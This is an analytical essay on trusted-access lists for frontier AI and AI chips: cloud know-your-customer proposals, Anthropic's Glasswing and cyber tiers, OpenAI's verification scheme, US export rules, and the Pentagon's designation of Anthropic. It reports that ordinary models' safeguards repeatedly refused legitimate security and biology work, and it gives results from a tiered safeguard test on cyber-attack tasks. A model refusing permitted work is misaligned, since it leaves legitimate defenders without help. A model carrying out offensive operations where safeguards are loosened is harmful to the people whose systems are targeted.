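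Some of the suggested warning signs are rather broad, such as senior managers with current ties to research institutions in a "country of concern". Plenty of ordinary scientists would fit that description. Under the proposal, these signs lead to a report rather than an automatic refusal, but a cautious cloud company might well prefer to turn the customer away.

Egan and Heim warn that an AI developer could evade the rules by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, just as some American bank customers broke up their transactions when banks had to report those above $10,000. They therefore want providers to share information with each other. A customer's stated purpose is also difficult to verify, partly because some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see what a customer is doing. Rules may also achieve little without enforcement. Regulators did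 not enforce the bank-reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies, which would also protect models from theft and turn away developers that lacked any licence the law required. If licences were required, a regulator would compile the list of licensed developers using criteria set in law.

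They also examined what a cloud company could check. From billing records and basic technical data, it can probably tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used. It cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless it can see the customer's code and data. A cloud company could therefore catch a developer training a very large model in secret, but could not reliably judge whether the model was safe.

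Another difficulty is that many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company's in-house computing. This would close a loophole, but the company would still be inspecting itself. Under Executive Order 14110, the United States had begun to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these checks to the largest American customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

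### A head start for defenders

These schemes mostly aim to keep bad users out. *Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 proposal on cyber defence, adds that developers should also get strong tools to selected defenders. Attackers can use open models, steal a restricted one or build their own, so a developer that refuses a capability to everyone may leave defenders worse off than if it had given some of them access.

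The list would be shorter for more capable models. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends promoting low-risk tools widely, giving medium-risk ones to verified users, and refusing the most dangerous by default to all but a few defenders. The developer or a government could keep an extremely capable model to itself and offer simulated attacks as a service, so that a power company, for example, would learn its own weaknesses without using the model.

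Developers would compile these lists, judging each organisation by its maturity (how securely and competently it could use the tool) and its criticality (how much else depends on it). A candidate would need a clean record, the means to monitor its own use, and some history of dealing with security incidents. Priority would go to "keystone defenders" such as the makers of operating systems, and to essential but poorly prepared organisations such as energy companies. Independent security researchers would come after them.

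Market share is one of the proposed measures of criticality, so the criteria favour large companies. This makes sense because Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, and fixing a flaw there protects far more people than fixing one in a start-up's product. But a strong AI model is also commercially valuable, and companies would receive it partly because they were already big.

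Toh and Jain's 2026 model first sorts AI systems into three tiers. Almost anyone could use systems for learning, systems for exploration would require registration as they became more capable, and only vetted organisations could use frontier systems. A regulator would consider each system's capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of these indicated. A moderately capable agent that could acquire resources or create other agents would therefore move towards the frontier tier.

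Toh and Jain do not claim that tiers eliminate misuse, and they concede that training compute, one of their measures of capability, becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. A regulator that sorted systems into their tiers would still have to do the hardest part of the job, which is deciding which organisations have a "legitimate need" for the strongest ones. The tiers also cannot restrict a model whose weights are already public.

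### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected defenders under the name Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay for the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners would share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

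*Asymmetry by Design*, the earlier proposal, had listed Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco as examples of keystone defenders. Ten months later, all five companies on that list were launch partners, as was the Linux Foundation. This overlap is decent evidence that security can explain the selection, although a company choosing its most valuable business contacts might have selected much the same partners.

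On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. That figure is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a threshold for membership. But Anthropic made the estimates itself and did not publish them or a list of the new members, so outsiders cannot check who met it. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

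Although Anthropic limited Mythos to a short list, unauthorised users reportedly reached it in April through an outside vendor's systems, according to a May letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) to the National Cyber Director. The letter also cites a news report that CISA, the federal agency that helps protect civilian networks, lacked access to the model in April.

Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released just over 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, but the gap is still large. Finding flaws early helps defenders only if they can fix them before attackers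 get a similar model, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such a model within six to twelve months.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose requests were repeatedly blocked by the safeguards on its ordinary models. The program was free to join and at first had a single level of access, covering the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026 the company merged it with Glasswing and created three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. All three include Mythos 5.1, so a customer's tier mainly determines which requests the safeguards block.

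| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Identity, plus a paid plan | Investigating incidents, analysing malware and confirming flaws |
| Red Team | In-house and government teams that test defences by attacking them, and security-testing firms | Business verification, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials, and a Team or Enterprise plan | Also simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test |
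| Specialized | A small group of organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | Vetting by Anthropic together with the US government | The widest range of tests, with the fewest blocks |

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic aimed to answer Defense applicants within a few days. Reviews for the Red Team tier could take a few weeks, during which qualifying organisations would have Defense access.

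In a test reported in the same article, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that involved planning and carrying out a multi-stage cyber operation, and ran each one five times. Without membership of the program, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50.

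Most of the offensive capability in this test therefore becomes available when a customer moves from Defense to Red Team, so it is sensible to put the stricter checks there. But individual researchers cannot apply for the Red Team tier, so a freelance tester with an excellent record gets a much weaker tool than an average employee of a testing firm. Anthropic can inspect a firm's login system and hold the firm responsible for its staff, which is harder to do with an individual. That may justify excluding individuals, even though some of them are very good testers.

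Refusal matters less to a customer that only wants to check its own code, because the generally available models can still review that code, look for flaws in it and help patch known ones. It is a bigger problem for a customer that wants to run simulated attacks, which the ordinary safeguards block.

Anthropic blocks ransomware and other highly disruptive actions in real time, even in the Red Team tier. It also normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. In October it exempted organisations that it had already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention. The exemption was due to last until eligible companies could keep the data in their own cloud storage. Until then, Anthropic would have less evidence about those customers than about others.

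Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier without needing new approval for models they already used. This spared them an interruption, but a member whose security had declined since April would not be rechecked when it changed tiers.

The two Glasswing announcements describe no procedure for removing a member, and no appeal for a member that is removed or an organisation that believes it was wrongly left out. The House letter of May asked the government to develop a voluntary framework clarifying eligibility, vetting and how companies revoke access after misuse. It did not ask for an appeal, which would matter more to an honest organisation that had been misjudged.

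### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with a more open design. Individuals could verify themselves automatically by submitting a photo of a government ID to the verification company Persona. They would then meet fewer refusals when using OpenAI's models for security work. A limited set of organisations got more permissive models.

In April OpenAI added tiers for users willing to prove they were cyber defenders. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests than the standard model. It can also help check compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI said it would expand access and loosen some cyber safeguards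 through another programme, Daybreak.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with Anthropic's list of about 40 organisations. The two did differ at the lower tiers, where anyone could try OpenAI's identity check without knowing somebody at the company. They differed less at the top. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI spoke of democratising access but required a further application for its best security tools. By October the companies had also become more alike, because Anthropic now accepted individuals into its Defense tier.

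Checking identity documents makes it easier to trace a user after an attack and harder for that user to return under another name, but it gives only limited evidence of trustworthiness, since a criminal can have a valid passport. OpenAI therefore still depends on monitoring what verified users do. According to Botcrawl, the company warned that it might limit its more permissive models where it could see little of how they were used, such as when a customer kept no data or reached the model through another company's platform.

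### Life sciences

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for biology, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives specialised access to eligible organisations whose research would otherwise trigger its safeguards. Liu's blog post about applying to the cyber programme, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes the two models as identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The same underlying model can therefore be fairly safe in its public version but dangerous if Anthropic gives the wrong customer the version with looser safeguards.

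This makes vetting more important than in an ordinary sales process, because a wrong decision removes a safeguard. It also lets Anthropic correct a mistake easily by moving the customer back to the ordinary version, which would still do most of what the customer needs.

### From an award to permission to use it

A scientist approved by an AI company may still be unable to use its model. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026), a study of academic access programmes, examines what happens between a company granting a researcher access and the university permitting them to use it. Lavinda calls this the authorisation gap.

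Lavinda collected the public terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Frontier AI companies ran six of them, including Anthropic's life-sciences programme, and universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the other four. Each programme was coded in two separate AI-assisted readings on ten points, such as who could apply, how long access lasted and who was liable for its use.

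Across all ten programmes, both readings found just three hidden requirements that only a university could meet, though she had expected many. The rules for getting in were usually clear, and nine programmes stated at least one condition of eligibility. The programmes were much less clear about what came afterwards, as six did not say how long access lasted and seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what they achieved. In eight programmes by one reading and nine by the other, the terms did not establish that a researcher could go from the award to the intended use without further action by the university.

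That last result is less reliable because it combines definite obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and because the two readings agreed only modestly more than chance would produce (a kappa of 0.275, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the terms don't mention a university's approval, that doesn't prove researchers had trouble getting it. The counts for missing durations and missing measures of use are firmer, since both readings produced the same totals.

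Lavinda also followed one award at an American university, where she was the lead researcher. She had a workspace with 25 seats, but university policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI products. She asked whether her team could use the workspace with public scientific information. The system created a ticket, but 18 days later she had received no substantive answer. A company could therefore count 25 seats as awarded while the team was still waiting for permission to use them. This is only one case, and Lavinda had an obvious interest in the outcome, so it can't establish how common such delays are.

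The gap probably favours rich universities, which are more likely to have lawyers and security staff who already review AI products. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised the related question of how access programmes for academics could avoid entrenching existing inequalities, and recommended standard procedures across companies. Standard terms would give a university less to review, but they would not ensure that its IT department responds, so Lavinda suggests that programmes also track how many awards lead to use and how long that takes.

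### Should companies keep these lists?

The best argument for letting AI companies choose their customers is that they know what their models can do. Anthropic could run the same challenges at different levels of access and see what each level made possible. A government official would need the company's help to learn as much. The company also runs the safeguards and can check most members' data for signs of misuse.

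Companies can also act quickly. Some Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for several weeks before the project became public. Speed mattered because attackers might soon have similar tools. But companies' speed advantage over government shrinks when their checks are thorough. Anthropic estimates a few weeks for Red Team applicants, which is close to the 30 days that the US export-control committee has to decide on a complete Validated End-User application.

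Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that access to models has become a competitive advantage in cyber security, so AI companies now help to decide which security firms have that advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, for example, which sell security products, were Glasswing partners from the first day. A smaller rival outside the group had to compete without Mythos, however good its own security was.

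Anthropic also had commercial ties to some of the companies it chose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all launch partners, and they also distributed Mythos to Glasswing participants through their cloud services. Their software is plainly critical, so these ties do not show that Anthropic picked them for business reasons. However, outsiders had only a general explanation of its choices. Publishing the selection criteria and the reason for each admission would make it much easier to check whether business interests played a part.

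Anthropic has responded to the charge of favouring large firms partly by providing funding. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch of Glasswing. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. These sums reach people whom a ranking by market share would miss. But they are smaller than the $100 million in credits for Glasswing and its additional participants, and credits are little use to a maintainer who lacks the time to deal with the flaws the model finds.

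Anthropic has a weaker answer on foreign members. All eleven outside partners named at launch were based in the United States. The June expansion helped, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. Anthropic said it intended to extend the program's reach much further. However, the Specialized tier requires a review with the US government, so a foreign power company seeking the strongest tools has to satisfy US officials, who do not answer to voters in the company's country.

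At the launch Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually be best placed to do this work. In October it was still making the decisions itself, with US officials taking part at the top tier. The House letter asked whether Congress should consider federal accreditation of defenders who may receive advanced cyber tools. A small security firm could then prove itself once and show the result to every AI company. But if officials refused accreditation for the wrong reasons, every company might turn the firm away, whereas a firm that Anthropic refuses today can still apply to OpenAI.

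## Lists of trusted chip buyers and data-centre operators, 2024 to 2026

Most of the strongest AI chips are in data centres whose owners rent the chips out, so a government that wants to control who uses them has to decide which operators to trust. In 2024 the United States began setting security standards that operators could apply to be approved under. By the end of 2026 it had dropped that system, and it now relies largely on where an operator is headquartered, along with an agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

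### Approving data centres in advance

In autumn 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the VEU programme to data centres. Operators could apply for sites outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), suppliers could ship advanced chips to a site listed by BIS without a licence if the goods, name and address matched the site's entry.

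Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS might ask a data-centre operator for detailed information about its customers, its safeguards for the technology and its compliance procedures. The review also covered physical and cyber security, according to *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding. The questions about customers were the main departure from the programme's original design, since a chip factory, unlike a data centre, doesn't rent out the machines it buys.

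The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. Asking for this first was a sensible correction after the earlier dispute over inspections in China, but the value of a government's promise depends on how willing it is to let inspectors in later.

It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre on these terms. Operators had little time to seek approval, because BIS rewrote the programme three and a half months later.

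### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It tightened controls on advanced chips, added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and revised the data-centre programme. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere unless an exception applied.

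The exceptions depended on which of three groups a country was in. The first group was the United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, where buyers faced few limits. BIS would normally refuse exports to the third group, which included China, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau. Most of the world was in the middle group, where the number of chips a buyer could get depended heavily on whether BIS had validated that buyer.

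The rule split validated data-centre operators into two classes. A "universal" validated end-user had its headquarters in a first-group country and could build in many countries under one authorisation. A "national" operator could have its headquarters anywhere outside the third group, but needed approval for each middle-group country where it wanted to build. The limits below are in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, then a standard processor for training AI models.

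| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Universal validated end-user | At least 75% of its AI computing in the first group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it; US companies also had to keep at least 50% in the United States |
| National validated end-user | About 320,000 chips in each approved country by the end of 2027 |
| Other buyers in a middle-group country | About 50,000 chips between them through 2027, under ordinary licences |
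| Small orders | About 1,700 chips a year for each buyer, without a licence or any effect on the country's total |

Both classes had to meet the same security standards, including FedRAMP High, the controls that the US government requires of cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed a year for three paragraphs of the conditions for validated data centres. Officials also created codes for recording shipments to each class, according to *New BIS License Types C76* (2025).

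### How the limits would have worked

Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owns the equivalent of a million H100s. It has to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries together. It can put the other 250,000 elsewhere, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it needs at least four countries to place all 250,000.

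The company might choose this allocation:

| Location | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 520,000 | 52% |
| Germany and Japan | 240,000 | 24% |
| India | 70,000 | 7% |
| Brazil | 70,000 | 7% |
| UAE | 60,000 | 6% |
| Malaysia | 40,000 | 4% |

If a customer in Abu Dhabi then wants 20,000 more chips, the company's UAE total would rise to 80,000, which is over the 7% limit. The company would first have to grow to about 1.14 million chips worldwide, for example by building more in Texas. The formula therefore rewarded companies for expanding at home before they expanded abroad.

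The percentage limit also favoured big companies. An American rival with 100,000 chips and the same security could put only 7,000 in the UAE under universal status. The rival might have done better with national status, which set a fixed ceiling, but would have needed separate approval for each country. A percentage limit makes more sense as a way to keep most of a company's computing under American control than as a measure of trust, because being ten times larger doesn't make a company's data centre in Abu Dhabi any safer.

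### The case for the rule and the case against

The Biden administration argued that it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that countries of concern were already using AI, including American-made AI, for purposes such as mass surveillance. The administration also wanted to agree security standards with companies and foreign governments while they were still building their data centres.

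The best argument for the rule is that operators want chips badly, so the United States can demand good security before they receive them but has much less influence once the chips are installed. The rule also told operators in advance what they had to do and how many chips they could get in return, which gave them more certainty than trusted lists usually offer.

Some of the limits had less to do with security, though. A data centre in London with the same guards, software and owner as one in Virginia would be about as hard to steal from, but the American operator could count only the Virginia one towards its 50% minimum. The administration defined a trusted company to serve an industrial aim as well as a security one.

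Allies disliked the country groups. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first group, which faced few limits. Spain and Germany were in it, while Portugal and Poland were in the middle group, and Polish buyers could reasonably ask why they were treated worse than German ones. The European Commission objected that all EU members should be able to buy American chips without limits.

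Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. The company stood to lose sales, which is a reason to discount its argument somewhat, but a country that could not get enough American chips would have had more reason to buy from Huawei. The size of that risk depended on how soon Huawei could have supplied good enough chips in large numbers, and Nvidia had an incentive to predict that it would be soon.

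### Withdrawn in May, still on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the decision came amid protests from industry and American partners and allies.

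These reasons were public and applied to every company, so the withdrawal looks like an ordinary change of policy. But BIS didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026, so for 18 months the regulations contained a system of trusted operators that officials had told everyone to ignore. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance still applied.

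BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that finally rescinded it. Nobody therefore knows from experience whether the Diffusion Rule's security standards would have kept chips away from Chinese companies, or whether its caps would have driven buyers to Huawei, as the two sides had mainly predicted.

The November 2026 rule also abolished the Data Center VEU status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). That status was separate from the older VEU programme for other goods. An operator that had spent two years improving its security to qualify as a validated data centre could no longer obtain the status.

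### Chips for the Gulf

In May 2025, the month it abandoned the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE. That November, the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The UAE gained more lasting access in July 2026, when the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) created a list of recipients there that could get advanced chips without a licence.

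| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | No | Does not cover government-owned companies or contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No | Must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to stay approved |
| Eight American AI companies and their subsidiaries | No | BIS names each parent company |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
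| Other companies | Yes | May ask BIS to add them |

Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* names G42 and Core42 as the two Emirati companies on the list, and Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) gives the number of American ones. The final recipient and everyone who will use the chips must be on the list, so a listed operator can't use its approval to get chips for an unlisted company. Separate American rules on prohibited uses and users still apply after approval.

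A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion, the same procedure that a chip factory used to join the VEU list in 2007. BIS decides case by case, based on American national security and foreign policy interests, and considers the applicant's record and ability to comply. This standard is much looser than the Diffusion Rule's. An applicant can't tell from it how much security would be enough, and a refused applicant would struggle to show that BIS had treated it unfairly.

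The rule gives some security reasons for trusting the UAE. BIS keeps an export control officer there and works with local authorities to stop smugglers from diverting goods. It describes the country as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade. The US and the UAE also cooperate militarily against Iran. These reasons are relevant, but most concern the country rather than G42.

BIS also gives economic reasons. It notes that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion, and says the chip approvals will not compromise data-centre construction in America. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Eases Export Controls on the UAE* (2026), the approvals depend on the UAE's renewed commitment to match them with investment in American AI infrastructure.

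A promise to invest in the United States doesn't stop anyone from diverting chips from the UAE, so this part of the agreement looks more like payment for access than a security check. The administration could answer that the investment keeps more of the world's computing in the United States, which the Biden administration had also treated as a matter of national security. I find that partly convincing, but the Diffusion Rule required every American operator with universal status to build at home, while the UAE's commitment was part of a deal with one government. A Kenyan operator with excellent security but no sovereign wealth fund behind it would have little to offer in such a negotiation.

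The deadline for G42 and Core42 is also odd. The companies can keep their place on the list by becoming "U.S. companies", a term BIS doesn't define in its explanation of the rule. American ownership or incorporation would have the advantage of making them easier for US courts and regulators to reach, but it wouldn't by itself change who works in their data centres or who rents the chips. If the companies don't become American, they can still apply through the ordinary procedure, which would let BIS check their conduct since July.

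MGX's position is harder to defend on the information BIS has published. The company is not on the list, so each export still needs a licence, but BIS has said it intends to view the applications favourably. Officials could explain why they trust MGX and list it if they have already examined it and found it trustworthy, but if they haven't, they have promised favourable treatment without the evidence to justify it.

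### American headquarters as a qualification

The November 2026 rule extended the use of nationality to other countries. BIS decided that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil posed a higher than normal risk of diversion, so exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there. They don't need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. The supplier then only has to send BIS detailed monthly reports on the products, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

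This rule in effect puts every American company on a trusted list without naming them. It is cheap to run, and American prosecutors can reach an American parent's assets and executives. But a careful Malaysian operator needs a licence that a careless American operator in Malaysia does not. Criminals might also try to set up an American parent company to qualify. Officials who read the monthly reports would be more likely to notice a newly formed company with no obvious business buying thousands of chips.

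Congress has considered an exemption that depends more on security. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let "trusted" American companies that meet security standards send chips to allied and neutral countries without individual licences. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. The November rule had meanwhile given American companies an exemption in five countries based on where the companies are headquartered.

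### What a host must know about its customers

The same rule is stricter about how operators use the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing to companies that are headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, or that have a parent company there. The exact threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. WilmerHale points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice that amount as a small order without a licence.

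This control applies to American operators too. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres that work as one. If an operator takes on such a customer after receiving the chips, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs approval.

The rule also makes exporters do much of the checking. They have to get enough information from a foreign data centre to show how it vets its customers and whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Exporters also have to consider whether an otherwise acceptable customer is training a model for a Chinese company. This resembles the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, with chip sellers now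 checking that cloud companies have vetted their customers.

There is an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies. BIS says these don't pose the same threat to national security. An operator might find it hard to prove that a customer uses its chips only for such systems, especially if it can't see the customer's data. It would then have to rely on a contract and the customer's word, or turn the customer away.

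BIS's legal power to do all this is doubtful. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it more authority over cloud computing, but Congress had not passed it. WilmerHale notes that BIS is now asserting the authority anyway. A foreign operator that loses chips under the rule could argue in court that BIS lacks this authority, an argument that Huawei, for example, never had.

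Officials disagreed about the rule too. In an unusual announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of a split within the government. BIS may have had sound legal doubts, or its leaders may have been worried about trade talks with China. Either way, the officials who grant the licences are applying a rule that others wrote.

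### Designers on a list of their own

Another trusted list covers companies that design chips. Manufacturers need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight explains that under the November rule, only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorised. Israeli designers are excluded from the list unless BIS has already approved them individually.

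The UAE joined one of those two groups in July 2026. On location alone, an Emirati chip designer therefore seems eligible for a status that an Israeli one can't get, although Israel has a far larger chip-design industry and is a close American partner. BIS moved the UAE for reasons that had little to do with chip design. When one trusted list is based on another, there is a risk that a decision about one kind of trust will change who qualifies for a different kind.

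### The American AI Exports Program

While these rules restrict who may receive American chips, the government has also been choosing American companies to help sell them. In Executive Order 14320, signed in July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI systems. Companies apply in consortia, each offering a "full-stack" package of hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. This is meant to let a foreign government buy the whole system from American suppliers instead of turning to China.

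The Commerce Secretary evaluates the proposals in consultation with the secretaries of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025). The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited the first applications in April 2026. The agency had received 78 when applications closed at the end of June.

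Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists what officials look for in a consortium, including its cybersecurity, its compliance with recognised standards, its plans for following export controls and preventing misuse, and its potential to advance the policy goals of the executive order. The security criteria are definite enough for a company to work on, but the policy criterion is so broad that officials could use it to justify choosing or excluding almost any large American AI company.

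A designated consortium may get introductions to foreign governments, priority review of its export licences, and faster referrals for federal financing. It isn't exempt from licensing, so designation is a weaker privilege than being on the UAE list. Designation could still be valuable, because if two companies want to sell similar systems to the same ministry and one gets its licence several months earlier, the other may never get a chance to compete.

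### "National champions"

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* explains that the label referred to companies chosen for the exports programme, and it lists the same benefits.

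Commerce then announced its selections under the name "American SI Exports Program". The administration had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, several of which lead more than one. The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The Journal's figure of more than two dozen may have included companies that belong to a consortium without leading it.

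If each consortium came from one application, Commerce accepted about 42% of applications. That isn't a very exclusive list, which is some evidence that officials didn't pick just a handful of favourites. But the number of consortia is a poor guide to how the benefits will be shared, because a company that leads several consortia can offer several packages to foreign buyers, with American diplomats helping to introduce each one.

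Smaller companies may do better under a second route that Commerce said would open on 30 November. Under this route, groups formed for a particular foreign deal need to supply only the parts that the deal requires. A start-up that makes security software for hospitals could join a sale without first finding partners to provide chips, data tools and a model.

Anthropic's appearance in the Journal's report was surprising because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The two decisions could be consistent, since a military buyer might object to a supplier's terms without doubting that its product is safe for a foreign hospital. But a foreign government would want to know why the United States was recommending a company that its own defence department had called a risk, and the programme's published criteria wouldn't explain why.

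## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, 2026

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. The company had refused to let the military use its AI model Claude for two purposes. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In one case the government put its entire file on the public docket, so outsiders can compare its stated reasons with the related emails, dates and public statements.

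### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

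In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

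On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

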